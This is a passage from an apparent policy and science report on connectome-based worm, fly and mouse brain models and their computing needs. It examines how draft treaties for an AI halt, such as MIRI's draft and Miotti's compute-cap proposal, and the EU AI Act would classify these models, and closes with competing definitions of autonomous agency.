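OpenWorm's network has other uses. *Syn2Logic* (2026) describes a system that converts a network of neurons into a chip design. The engineers tested it on OpenWorm's simplest version, which has identical neurons, a constant input to each neuron and the same strength for every synapse. The finished circuit advances the whole network by one step per clock cycle. They checked whether it reproduced the software's spikes and did not compare it with living worms. A claim that a device "runs the worm's connectome" may mean only that the device reproduces the output of a simulation like this one.

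### BAAIWorm

The most complete attempt to get a worm model to sense and act is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024. It reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes and three-dimensional body but, unlike OpenWorm, feeds information from the surroundings back to the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the team built it.

The team modelled 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel. They checked the models of five neurons against electrode recordings and set the other neurons' parameters by functional group. They then used optimisation to find synaptic properties that would make the network behave as it does in recordings of living worms. They did not require each synapse to match the transmitter its neuron is known to use, so a connection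 that is excitatory in the worm could be inhibitory in the model.

The simulated worm's body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles. It moves through a fluid simplified enough for the simulation of body and surroundings to run in real time, at 30 frames a second. The worm's only behavior in this setting is following a chemical attractant, zigzagging as real worms do.

The model's agreement with real brain activity is moderate. For every pair of neurons, the team compared how closely the two neurons' activity rose and fell together in the model and in the recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since the team had tuned the synapses to reproduce such recordings, this error measures how well the tuning worked and does not show that the model would predict anything new.

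The team also found that removing the neurons' branches, or their synapses and gap junctions, from the finished model disrupted activity throughout the network and impaired forward movement. So the behaviour depends on the connections, but a different set of connections might have worked just as well after the same tuning. Testing this would require scrambling the wiring, tuning the model again and checking whether the worm still found its target, as other researchers have since done for the fly.

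BAAIWorm's synaptic weights are frozen after tuning, so it responds to the same chemical in the same way every time. A living worm learns to approach smells it associates with food and to avoid temperatures at which it was harmed. It also sleeps, and when food disappears it searches nearby before going further away. BAAIWorm has fewer than half of the worm's neurons, well below the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a "whole brain". OpenWorm meets that requirement but fails another because its neurons are all alike.

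Other models let the body influence the neurons before BAAIWorm did. At the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Eli Shlizerman and Jimin Kim of the University of Washington presented a model worm with 279 neurons whose activity changes when something pushes on its body. They tested it by injecting current into chosen neurons and applying external forces. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes a later model from the same university that combines the complete connectome with seven interchangeable modules for neurons, muscles and posture. It crawls forwards and backwards in response to the appropriate stimulus. Both models include more of the worm's neurons than BAAIWorm does, but represent each one in less detail.

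### The plan to measure a whole worm

OpenWorm set out to assemble data that other laboratories had already published. Boyden and the University of Pennsylvania's Konrad Körding think those data will never be enough. In their October 2025 paper, *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, they argued that the datasets are too small and come from different worms, so nobody can match one animal's molecules and wiring to its own brain activity.

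Researchers have proposed taking all the measurements from the same worm, then repeating the process in many worms. They would first perturb neurons in the living worm to build an input-output map, a table of each neuron's effect on every other. They would then preserve the worm and enlarge its tissue with a swelling gel, a method called expansion microscopy, so that an ordinary light microscope could show the wiring and the proteins at each synapse.

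The first simulation could be built from the input-output map alone, with each measured response serving as a node in an artificial neural network. More detailed models would add the molecules. Researchers would test the predictions of either kind of model. For example, they might remove an ion channel in the model, edit the gene for that channel in a living worm, and compare the two. No worm model described so far has passed a test of this kind across the whole nervous system.

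Parts of the plan already work. One team has bred worms in which every neuron carries a light-sensitive switch and an indicator of its activity, without the two interfering. Expansion microscopy is less ready because the worm's tough outer skin keeps out the labels, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that reliable results are still hard to get. Haspel and colleagues proposed a similar programme of stimulation in 2023. They expected it to take thousands of hours of experiments but published no budget.

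It is uncertain how many worms would be enough. A rough estimate comes from Simeon and colleagues, who in 2024 ignored the wiring and trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. Their networks could predict the next 20 to 30 time steps of brain activity, each about 0.7 seconds long. For the type of network that improved most steadily, doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. Predicting 180 steps instead of 20 would take a ninefold improvement. At that rate, it would require nearly five doublings, or about 30 times as much data, from about 8,400 worms. This estimate assumes that the trend continues, and it applies only to passive recordings. Experiments that stimulate neurons should reveal more per worm, because they show which neuron affects which.

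Newer models combine biology with recordings. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, focuses on the neurons that switch the worm between crawling forward and reversing. It models only that function, and the full set of measurements that Boyden and Körding want does not yet exist for any worm.

### The mouse has no complete map

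Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. The largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of one male mouse's visual cortex, which the MICrONS project published in 2025. It is roughly 0.2% of the brain by volume and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The Allen Institute in Seattle, which helped to lead the work, calls it a "functional wiring diagram" because the team had also recorded the activity of neurons in the block while the mouse was alive.

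A cubic millimetre of mouse brain is enough to study how neighbouring neurons connect, but too little to trace a complete path from the eye to a movement, because many of its fibres begin or end elsewhere in the brain. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of the brain.

The cost of going further depends mostly on proofreading. At today's rodent price of $1,000 per neuron, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost about $70 billion. If the entire process cost $100 per neuron, as it does for small animals, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. The $70 billion figure is probably too high for a project that starts in a few years, because the latest tracing software makes at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds. Zanichelli and colleagues think this has already cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for blocks of a cubic millimetre.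 Images of the whole brain would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes) before compression.

MIT's McGovern Institute cites an estimate that mapping the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. Mapping the fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, took hundreds of scientists six years. Counting from 2026, the mouse map would be ready between 2036 and 2041, which leaves little or no time to build the convincing mouse emulation that Schons hopes for in the 2030s. A ten-year halt to AI that began now might end before anyone had a mouse connectome to simulate.

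### A simulated mouse cortex

Modellers have simulated large parts of the mouse brain anyway. In 2025 a team ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a newer simulator designed for 100 trillion synapses, reports that the Fugaku model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and used 145,728 of the machine's computing nodes. The neurons were "biophysical", meaning that their equations represent the electrical processes in a cell and not just a firing threshold.

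There is no neuron-by-neuron wiring map of the whole cortex, so the modellers had to generate connections from more general knowledge of which kinds of cell connect to which. The simulation averages about 2,900 synapses per neuron, compared with about 4,400 in the MICrONS block. It covers only the cortex, and its 9 million neurons are about an eighth of those in a mouse brain.

A simulation of this size had been run before. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a much earlier run of a mouse-sized cortex on 4,096 processors, with 8 million neurons and 6,300 synapses per neuron, or about twice as many synapses in total as on Fugaku. The Fugaku team added detail within each neuron, which takes a lot of computing power. Their program reached an estimated 7.31 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating an entire mouse brain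 in real time with simpler neurons would take only about 0.1 petaflops.

All of these numbers measure computing performance, not whether the simulated cortex would respond to a sight or a touch as a mouse's does. To find that out, researchers would need to compare the simulation with recordings from living mice. Such comparisons are easier for smaller models of well-studied regions. A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute gives the example of a 230,000-neuron model of a column of visual cortex, and it describes mouse models in general as covering only certain regions.

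At least one team has connected a simulated mouse brain to a body. In a 2023 study cited in *CORTEX* (2024), a spiking model of the cortex, basal ganglia, cerebellum and thalamus was linked to a simulated mouse skeleton with muscles, and part of the model ran on Fugaku. The model is embodied, but it is not based on a connectome, so it cannot be an emulation of any particular mouse.

### The virtual rodent

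The rodent model that moves most convincingly is controlled by artificial neural networks, not a copied brain. To make this "virtual rodent", published in 2024, Aldarondo and colleagues recorded the movements of real rats, built a simulated rat body and used deep reinforcement learning to train the networks to control it. They rewarded the networks for reproducing the recorded movements.

The trained network's activity predicted the activity of neurons in two of the rats' movement-related brain regions, the motor cortex and part of the striatum, better than any measurement of the rats' movements did. This is probably because the network and the brain both have to work out the forces that will produce a desired movement. Neuroscientists can now study a controller that resembles the brain's in some respects and is much easier to analyze.

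But nothing in the virtual rodent's network corresponds to a particular neuron or synapse in a rat. By Zanichelli and colleagues' distinction, the virtual rodent is a simulation, and its controller is ordinary machine-learned software, like the walking controllers of Eon's fly. Videos of the virtual rodent and BAAIWorm side by side would give a viewer the false impression that the rodent copies more of an animal.

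The table sorts the parts of these models the same way as the parts of the fly models. It omits hand-set choices, which every model contains. BAAIWorm's synapses could go under "fitted" or "trained", because an algorithm adjusted them to match measurements.

| Model | Copied | Fitted | Trained | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm (current version) | Wiring; arrangement of muscles; shape of the body | Ion channels, partly from muscle cells and other species | Nothing | Differences between neurons; individual synapse strengths; sensory feedback; neuropeptides; plasticity |
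| BAAIWorm | Wiring and shapes of 136 neurons; shape of the body | Electrical properties of five neurons, extended to the others | Synaptic properties, by optimisation against brain recordings | More than half the neurons; neuropeptides; plasticity |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Approximate size of the cortex | Electrical behaviour of the neurons | Nothing | Measured wiring between individual neurons; the rest of the brain; a body |
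| Virtual rodent | Shape and joints of a rat's body | Nothing in the controller | The entire controller | All of the rat's neurons and wiring |

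## Where the draft rules for a halt would place these models

Whether a halt would permit the worm, fly and mouse models depends on how its text defines AI, training and dangerous research. The most detailed text available is MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes three main controls: limits on the computation used to train an AI, monitoring of large groups of AI chips, and restrictions on some kinds of research. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the system, and a technical body would handle approvals and inspections. The draft describes its numbers as best guesses that need more study, so a negotiated treaty might use different ones.

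An emulation can escape one of these controls and still fall under another.

### The definition of AI

Article II defines AI as any computer system whose tasks involve thinking, planning, learning or acting "in physical, social or cyber domains". The definition includes systems that work under varying and unpredictable conditions and systems that improve with experience. Scher and colleagues adapted the wording from a US Senate bill to protect AI whistleblowers. They concede that it is "possibly too broad" and want to refine it to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. They chose a broad definition because, if a treaty banned only machine learning, developers could make rapid progress with another method that the treaty didn't cover.

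A stored connectome falls outside this definition because it performs no task. The simulated mouse cortex on Fugaku and the 2024 fly brain model, which turns one pattern of spikes into another, probably fall outside it too. The three embodied models fit the definition if moving a simulated body counts as taking action. BAAIWorm steers towards a chemical, the simulated fly of Minnick and colleagues searches arenas for odours, and the virtual rodent reproduces a rat's movements.

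The main reason it matters whether an emulation counts as AI is that the draft's training limits apply only to AI. Anyone could still run a worm emulation classified as AI. But the draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. This presumption would apply to a mouse project that exceeded its computing limit, even if the emulation was harmless.

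### What counts as training

The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Parameters are the numbers that determine how information passes through a neural network, such as the strengths of its connections.

Building most of these models involved a training run of this kind. The virtual rodent's controller and the walking controllers of Eon's fly were trained with ordinary machine learning. BAAIWorm's makers optimised its synapses against brain recordings. Guan and colleagues searched for the best settings for each network. Shiu's team tuned only one number, but even that could qualify, because it sets the strength of every synapse in their model of the fly's brain. The Fugaku cortex is the clearest exception because it has no trained parts.

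This breadth does little harm in practice, because the draft leaves small training runs alone. It measures them in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Article IV sets these limits:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval and face no oversight.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing.
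- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits training.
- For further training of an existing model, the prohibition starts at 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues put the upper limit slightly below the computation behind some leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3×10^24 FLOP.

Training a fly's body controller would take far less compute than even the draft's lower limit, the monitored threshold. An Nvidia H100, the draft's reference chip, performs 990 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At full speed, it performs about 8.6×10^19 FLOP in a day, under 1% of the threshold, and would need nearly four months to reach it.

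By a common rule of thumb, training a neural network takes six operations per parameter for each example. A controller with a million parameters, trained for ten billion steps, would therefore need 6×10^16 FLOP, or about a minute on an H100. The draft does not specify whether computation for the physics of the simulated body also counts. If it did, and took a hundred times as much computation as the network, the total would still be only 0.06% of the monitored threshold. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any particular fly, but they would have to be too low by a factor of more than a thousand for the training to reach the threshold.

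### How much computing each animal needs

The draft's other main measure is the size of the computer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power needed to run brain models. They don't estimate the computing power needed to fit the models to data, because it varies too much for a reliable general figure.

Synapses usually account for most of the cost. A time-based simulation updates every synapse at each step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a signal has arrived. That makes 10,000 updates a second. If each update of a simple synapse takes about eight operations, which is a rough assumption, then:

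FLOP per second = number of synapses × 10,000 × 8

Emulating a fly brain with 50 million synapses in real time takes about 4×10^12 FLOP per second. At 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres has about 250 billion synapses and needs 2×10^16 FLOP per second. A human brain with 175 trillion synapses would need 1.4×10^19 FLOP per second, or about 14,000 H100s running at full FP16 speed, which is not far from Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs.

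The table applies this formula to each animal. The last two columns show how long each simulation could run before its total operations reached the draft's thresholds, which matters if running the model counts as training it.

| Brain | Synapses | FLOP per second | H100s at FP16 speed | H100s at FP32 speed | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 6,200 | 5×10^8 | under 1 | under 1 | 600,000 years | 60 million years |
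| Fly | 50 million | 4×10^12 | under 1 | under 1 | 80 years | 8,000 years |
| Mouse | 250 billion | 2×10^16 | 20 | 300 | 6 days | 19 months |
| Human | 175 trillion | 1.4×10^19 | 14,000 | 210,000 | 12 minutes | 20 hours |

The worm's figure is too low for a model like BAAIWorm, which divides each neuron into many compartments, but the worm has so few neurons that the error hardly matters. The mouse's figure matters much more, and it is about 200 times the 0.1 petaflops (10^14 FLOP per second) that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse brain.

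The most likely reason the two figures differ is the simulation method. Event-driven software updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect to cut computation by a couple of orders of magnitude. Few GPU programs work this way yet, and the reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once. A real mouse emulation could fall between the two figures, or above both if it needs more biological detail. The more complex scenario from Zanichelli and colleagues gives each neuron five compartments, but they warn that a faithful model might need hundreds.

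The choice of number format makes the chip count even less certain. An H100 reaches 990 trillion operations a second only when its specialised circuits multiply large grids of 16-bit numbers (FP16), the main work of a language model. Its ordinary circuits perform about 67 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers (FP32), roughly a fifteenth as many. Brain simulations often need the ordinary circuits because they solve a separate equation for each neuron and look up connections scattered across memory. The mouse emulation therefore needs 20 chips by the FP16 rating and 300 by the FP32 rating. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic when they estimate computing power but 32-bit numbers when they estimate memory, so their chip counts for computing tend to be low.

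The changing state of a mouse brain takes up an estimated one to two terabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need 13 to 25 of them even if it required little computation.

Fitting a model by gradient descent takes roughly three times as much computation as running it for the same simulated time, so the figures for running these models also give a rough estimate for fitting them. A team could fit a fly model on 26 years of simulated fly time before reaching the monitored threshold. With the time-based method, a team fitting a whole mouse brain would reach that threshold after 46 hours of simulated mouse time and the prohibition after about six months. Event-driven software would increase the 46 hours to about a year.

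A team could instead fit the mouse model one brain region at a time and keep each run below the threshold. Neuroscientists often work this way already, for scientific reasons. But the draft restricts research on training methods designed to evade its thresholds, so the team might have to convince inspectors that it divided the work for other reasons.

### The limit on chips

The draft requires governments to place every covered chip cluster in a declared, monitored facility. A cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or about 1.6×10^16 FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly to fit the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s, running at half their top speed in an 8-bit format, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own them.

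A mouse emulation would need almost exactly the computing power set by this limit, even though it would not train anything. The time-based estimate of 2×10^16 FLOP per second is slightly over the limit. With event-driven software, one chip could handle the arithmetic, but the emulation might need more memory than sixteen chips have. The draft rates a cluster by its chips' maximum speed, not by the work they are doing, so a laboratory that needed 300 H100s for 32-bit arithmetic would have a cluster almost twenty times the limit.

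Researchers could stay under the limit by running the mouse emulation slower than real time. On 16 H100s doing 32-bit arithmetic, simulating one minute of mouse brain activity would take about 19 minutes. That would be fast enough for many experiments, but not for connecting the model to a physical robot. The 16 chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, which is enough for the smaller estimate of what the model needs but not the larger.

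Scher and colleagues also raise the possibility of lowering the limit to eight H100s. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the limit at 16 but notes that this is twice what the book calls clearly safe. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for a mouse brain by either estimate.

A fly emulation needs less than one chip, but fly researchers could still come under the monitoring rules because the draft counts chips in the same place as one cluster. It gives three eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example, and many large research institutes have that much hardware. They might have to move it to a declared data centre and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this a heavy burden, since people already rent computing this way. Their list of covered clusters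 includes every supercomputer, so a repeat of the Fugaku simulation would also need a monitored facility.

Inside such a facility, Article VII allows inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to check that the operators described it accurately. An emulation would probably pass these checks, since its operators could declare what it does, but the restrictions on how the chips operate would cause problems.

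With the algorithms of 2025, training an AI requires much faster links between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore install slow cables in a cluster and be fairly sure that nobody was using it for training. But a brain simulation spread over many chips also needs fast links, because neurons on one chip keep sending spikes to neurons on others. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. Slow cables would severely slow a mouse emulation even if it involved no training.

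The draft also allows limits on numerical precision, which would suit emulation better. AI developers mostly use 16-bit or smaller numbers, whereas brain modellers often use 32 bits or more. Inspectors could permit only high-precision arithmetic on some clusters, which would hold back AI much more than brain simulation. But if inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owners would have to switch it off.

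### When the simulated animal learns

So far, modellers have kept training and running separate. They fit the parameters, freeze them and then run the model, as with BAAIWorm. A brain with plasticity removes this separation because it changes its own connections whenever it is active.

On a literal reading of the draft, changing a model's synapses through learning rules is training, because the strengths of the synapses are parameters and the rules that change them are learning methods. The definition includes reinforcement learning as an example. The learning rule that Minnick and colleagues added to their fly fits particularly well, because it relies on dopamine, which acts in flies somewhat like a reward or punishment signal.

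The best argument against this reading is that some learning rules arguably don't fit the word "optimizes". Under one common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. Nobody specifies a goal, the rule doesn't search for the settings that best achieve one, and a scientist might switch it on only to see what happens. But the draft's phrase "search/learning methods" appears broad enough to cover rules without an explicit goal. A narrower reading would also let a developer avoid the limits by training a powerful AI with similar rules.

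Short-term plasticity is easier to exclude than long-term plasticity, which changes an emulation's parameters. Some synapses weaken for a few seconds after heavy use, as their supply of transmitter runs down, and then recover. This resembles a language model adapting to the text in its prompt. Scher and colleagues leave prompting out of their list of methods for creating frontier models because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

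If learning counts as training, inspectors must decide which operations to count. They could count only those that change the synapses, or they could count the whole simulation, because the changes depend on all of its activity. AI developers must count the operations that pass data through a network during training, so counting the whole simulation is more consistent.

The last two columns of the table then apply. A learning fly could run for 80 years before anyone had to report it. A learning mouse would need approval after six days, and its owners would have to stop it after 19 months, short of a laboratory mouse's lifespan of about two years. If it already existed when the agreement took effect, they would have to stop it after about two months, under the lower limit for existing models. A human emulation would have 20 hours. With event-driven software, the mouse could run for about three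 years without approval, but that estimate leaves out the computation needed for long-term plasticity, as do both scenarios in Zanichelli and colleagues.

The draft's approval process does not suit an emulated animal that learns. Developers must submit all their training data before they start, but an embodied mouse emulation would learn from its own experiences, which do not exist yet. Above the monitored threshold, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, so the technical body would have to add rules of synaptic plasticity to a list meant for AI methods. Inspectors can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. They may also ask for copies of the model during training, which would be easier to provide because researchers can save a simulated brain at any moment.

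The draft allows the technical body to authorise exceptions for safe activities, even above 10^24 FLOP, and gives self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. Animal emulation could also be exempted if neither the United States nor China objected.

An exception for an emulated mouse would be reasonable, because FLOP are a poor guide to what an emulated animal can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they count operations because nobody can reliably predict what an AI will be able to do before training it. They base their thresholds on the abilities of existing AI models, whereas most of a brain emulation's operations go into reproducing biology. An emulated mouse that had used 10^24 FLOP would have learned roughly what a living mouse can learn in 19 months.

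The same measure fails in the opposite direction for a human emulation. An emulation gets most of its abilities from the brain that researchers copied, and copying them requires no training run. If a team could read every synapse's strength directly from the tissue, the resulting emulation could reason and plan as soon as it started, with a training total of zero. The training limits would not apply until it began to learn. Inspectors could detect the project from its 14,000 or more chips, but the draft does not prohibit a monitored cluster from running a model that nobody has trained, so they would need the research rules to stop it.

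### The research rules

Article VIII restricts only research that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It permits and encourages work on specific applications, including drug discovery and task-specific robotics, and does not restrict research focused on scientific discovery, as long as neither advances general cognitive abilities.

Almost everything researchers now do with worms and flies fits within these exemptions. Mapping a brain, testing a taste circuit and making a virtual fly walk do not bring superintelligence noticeably closer. The software that traces neurons through microscope images is a trained AI, but a specialised one, like a program for medical diagnosis. Mapping a whole mouse brain would probably require a monitored facility to process the images, but not special permission for the science.

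Two of the listed restrictions come closer to applying. One covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, including methods that would greatly reduce the computing it needs. Scher and colleagues take the fact that people learn from far less data than AI does as a sign that much more efficient algorithms exist. A neuroscientist who worked out how a brain learns so efficiently might therefore have made a restricted discovery. The draft requires each country to set up secure channels for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries.

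The other restriction covers the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and it could affect emulation sooner. Some engineers build neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of spiking neurons and could run brain models much more efficiently. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one neuromorphic system, Intel's Hala Point, with over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A mouse brain has far fewer neurons but about twice as many synapses. The draft's definition of an AI chip may include hardware made for other purposes that can be adapted to AI, so the draft could restrict a more efficient successor to Hala Point even if its designers only wanted to simulate mouse brains.

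Neuromorphic chips would also be hard to measure against the cluster limit. The draft rates a chip by how many multiplications and additions it can do each second and by the size of the numbers involved. A spiking chip saves energy by doing very little conventional arithmetic, so a large neuromorphic system could be rated below a few ordinary GPUs.

In their notes on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues say they want to be able to restrict other routes to advanced AI, "e.g., connectomics, brain-inspired AI", if research on them seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Connectomics is the starting point for emulation. The article itself mentions other AI paradigms only in general terms, so it does not restrict connectomics now.

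The draft rules do not define "likely". The technical body's research division would decide, and could class a restricted topic as either Controlled or Banned. People could continue Controlled research if they let the division monitor and review it. Governments would have to prevent Banned research, as well as funding, teaching, hosting and publishing it.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for 30 days. To last longer, the change needs the approval of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto it. Under the companion treaty, a majority of a 15-member council could approve the change, so neither country could protect its brain-mapping projects alone.

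Scher and colleagues worry about alternative routes partly because these would probably need much less computing than today's AI, and a small team using ordinary hardware would be hard to find. This concern applies well to a brain-inspired algorithm but much less to full emulation, which at human scale would need thousands of chips and, before that, a brain-mapping project too large to hide. Restricting connectomics would therefore stop the most visible part of the work, but someone could still develop a brain-inspired learning algorithm on a desktop computer.

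Verification could still affect emulation researchers before any ban. Under Article IX, governments would stay in contact with people in fields adjacent to restricted research. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in selected high-risk organisations. This would be unusual scrutiny for a graduate student tracing fly neurons, but it would be practical because Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that no more than about 5,000 people work in brain emulation and overlapping areas.

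### How other texts would treat them

An earlier proposal defines AI even more broadly but focuses less on research. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) includes any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human", embodied robots and software agents that pursue goals, and systems that act without much human oversight in unpredictable circumstances. The embodied worm and fly would almost certainly count as AI under this definition.

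Miotti's proposed treaty would ban AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those that take more than 10^21. The treaty counts the computing needed to develop a system, not just to train it, so it might include the computing used to trace neurons through brain images. A mouse brain emulation that learns would reach the lower threshold in about 14 hours if running it counted as development. Its owners would then have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments.

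The two texts also count operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, which suits brain models but leaves open how to count the 16-bit operations common in AI training. The MIRI draft deals with this by converting to 16-bit operations or counting the total, whichever is higher.

The older treaty is much clearer about human emulations. It prohibits developing or using human-level AI, regardless of how much computing went into it. It would therefore ban a copied human mind that had never undergone a training run, but it would not restrict connectomics or neuromorphic chip design.

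The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes much looser limits in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and, unlike the MIRI drafters, would also cap an AI's running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. His strictest rules below those caps apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An emulated fly might have high autonomy but not the other two. By the time-based estimate, even a human emulation would run at about a seventh of his speed limit, though it could still face strict rules because it would have all three qualities.

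The European Union's AI Act is already law, but it regulates how people use and sell AI and does not halt its development. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, which can influence "physical or virtual environments", so a simulated arena is enough to meet that part of the definition. It is less clear whether a copied brain "infers" in the Act's sense, because the term was written for machine learning and systems that reason from encoded knowledge. Eon's fly probably qualifies anyway because it uses trained walking controllers.

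The Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. University models of worms, flies and mice would qualify, but a company that put a fly-derived controller into a commercial drone would lose the exemption. Because the exemption depends on purpose, not computing power or ability, it would cover a human emulation in a research laboratory as fully as a worm emulation.

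## Whether an emulated animal in a simulated body is an autonomous agent

Some proposed rules for AI depend on whether a system is an agent. Miotti's treaty covers software agents that pursue goals, and Aguirre's strictest rules depend partly on autonomy. A virtual fly that finds its own food might qualify as an agent, but under the same definition so would a thermostat. Some biologists and cognitive scientists use a definition that excludes both.

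### Three ways to define an agent

AI textbooks define agents broadly. *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), a chapter of a widely used textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that ...". Even a calculator's square-root function qualifies, since it perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. Russell and Norvig offer the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

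Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that almost any program fits this definition. They added that an autonomous agent must act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and that its actions must affect what it senses later. This excludes a payroll program, because its output doesn't normally change its next input. A thermostat still qualifies, as they admit, because they count a goal built in by a designer as the system's own agenda.

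The word "autonomous" has two meanings in this literature. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, part of another AI textbook, an autonomous agent is one that acts without human intervention. Russell and Norvig mention this everyday meaning but prefer a stronger one, in which a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. A system that relies entirely on what its designer built in has no autonomy, however well it performs. In policy research, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a version of the stronger meaning when describing AI that pursues goals independently.

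Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, found most existing definitions too loose. They proposed three conditions and required an agent to meet all of them:

- Individuality: the system itself creates and maintains the distinction between itself and its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
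- Normativity: the system regulates its activity according to norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

Their examples show what each condition excludes. A gas in a container isn't an individual, because only the container holds it together. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother is the one acting. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors serve no norm. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, because it builds and repairs itself, drives its own movement and depends on the food to survive.

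Barandiaran and colleagues also express the asymmetry mathematically. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment and *Q* the conditions under which the two interact:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

These equations are symmetrical, because each side affects the other. An agent can also, at certain times, change some of the conditions, *p*, that belong to *Q*:

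Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Their example is a diver on a cliff. While she stands there, she and the rock only push against each other. When she jumps, she changes the conditions of the interaction, even though gravity then causes most of her movement.

In their full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so any of them would run down in isolation. The network also depends on its environment, and it adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going. This is where its norms come from, since whatever threatens the network is bad by the network's own standard. The definition does not require life, and the processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still understands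 agency as organised autonomy, in systems ranging from protocells to people.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on four scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is the difficulty of the goals a system can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. The table paraphrases three levels of each scale.

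| Scale | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does one task automatically; a person directly oversees the rest | Does most tasks alone but needs a person's input on critical decisions | Does everything without oversight |
| Efficacy | Limited effects in a simulation | Limited effects in the physical world, or near-total control of a simulation | Near-total control of a physical environment |
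| Goal complexity | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals | Generates its own goals without limit |
| Generality | One task | Several kinds of task that need different mental abilities | Every human cognitive task |

The framework rates AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, at 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2 on the same measures. The framework requires an agent to have a goal of some kind, but not beliefs or desires like a person's.

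### The argument that a moratorium covers emulated animals

Someone who wants a moratorium to cover emulated animals could argue as follows:

1. An embodied emulation closes a loop between sensing and acting, because its actions change what it senses next.
2. No person chooses each of its actions.
3. Any system that meets these two descriptions is an autonomous agent.
4. A moratorium targets autonomous agents.
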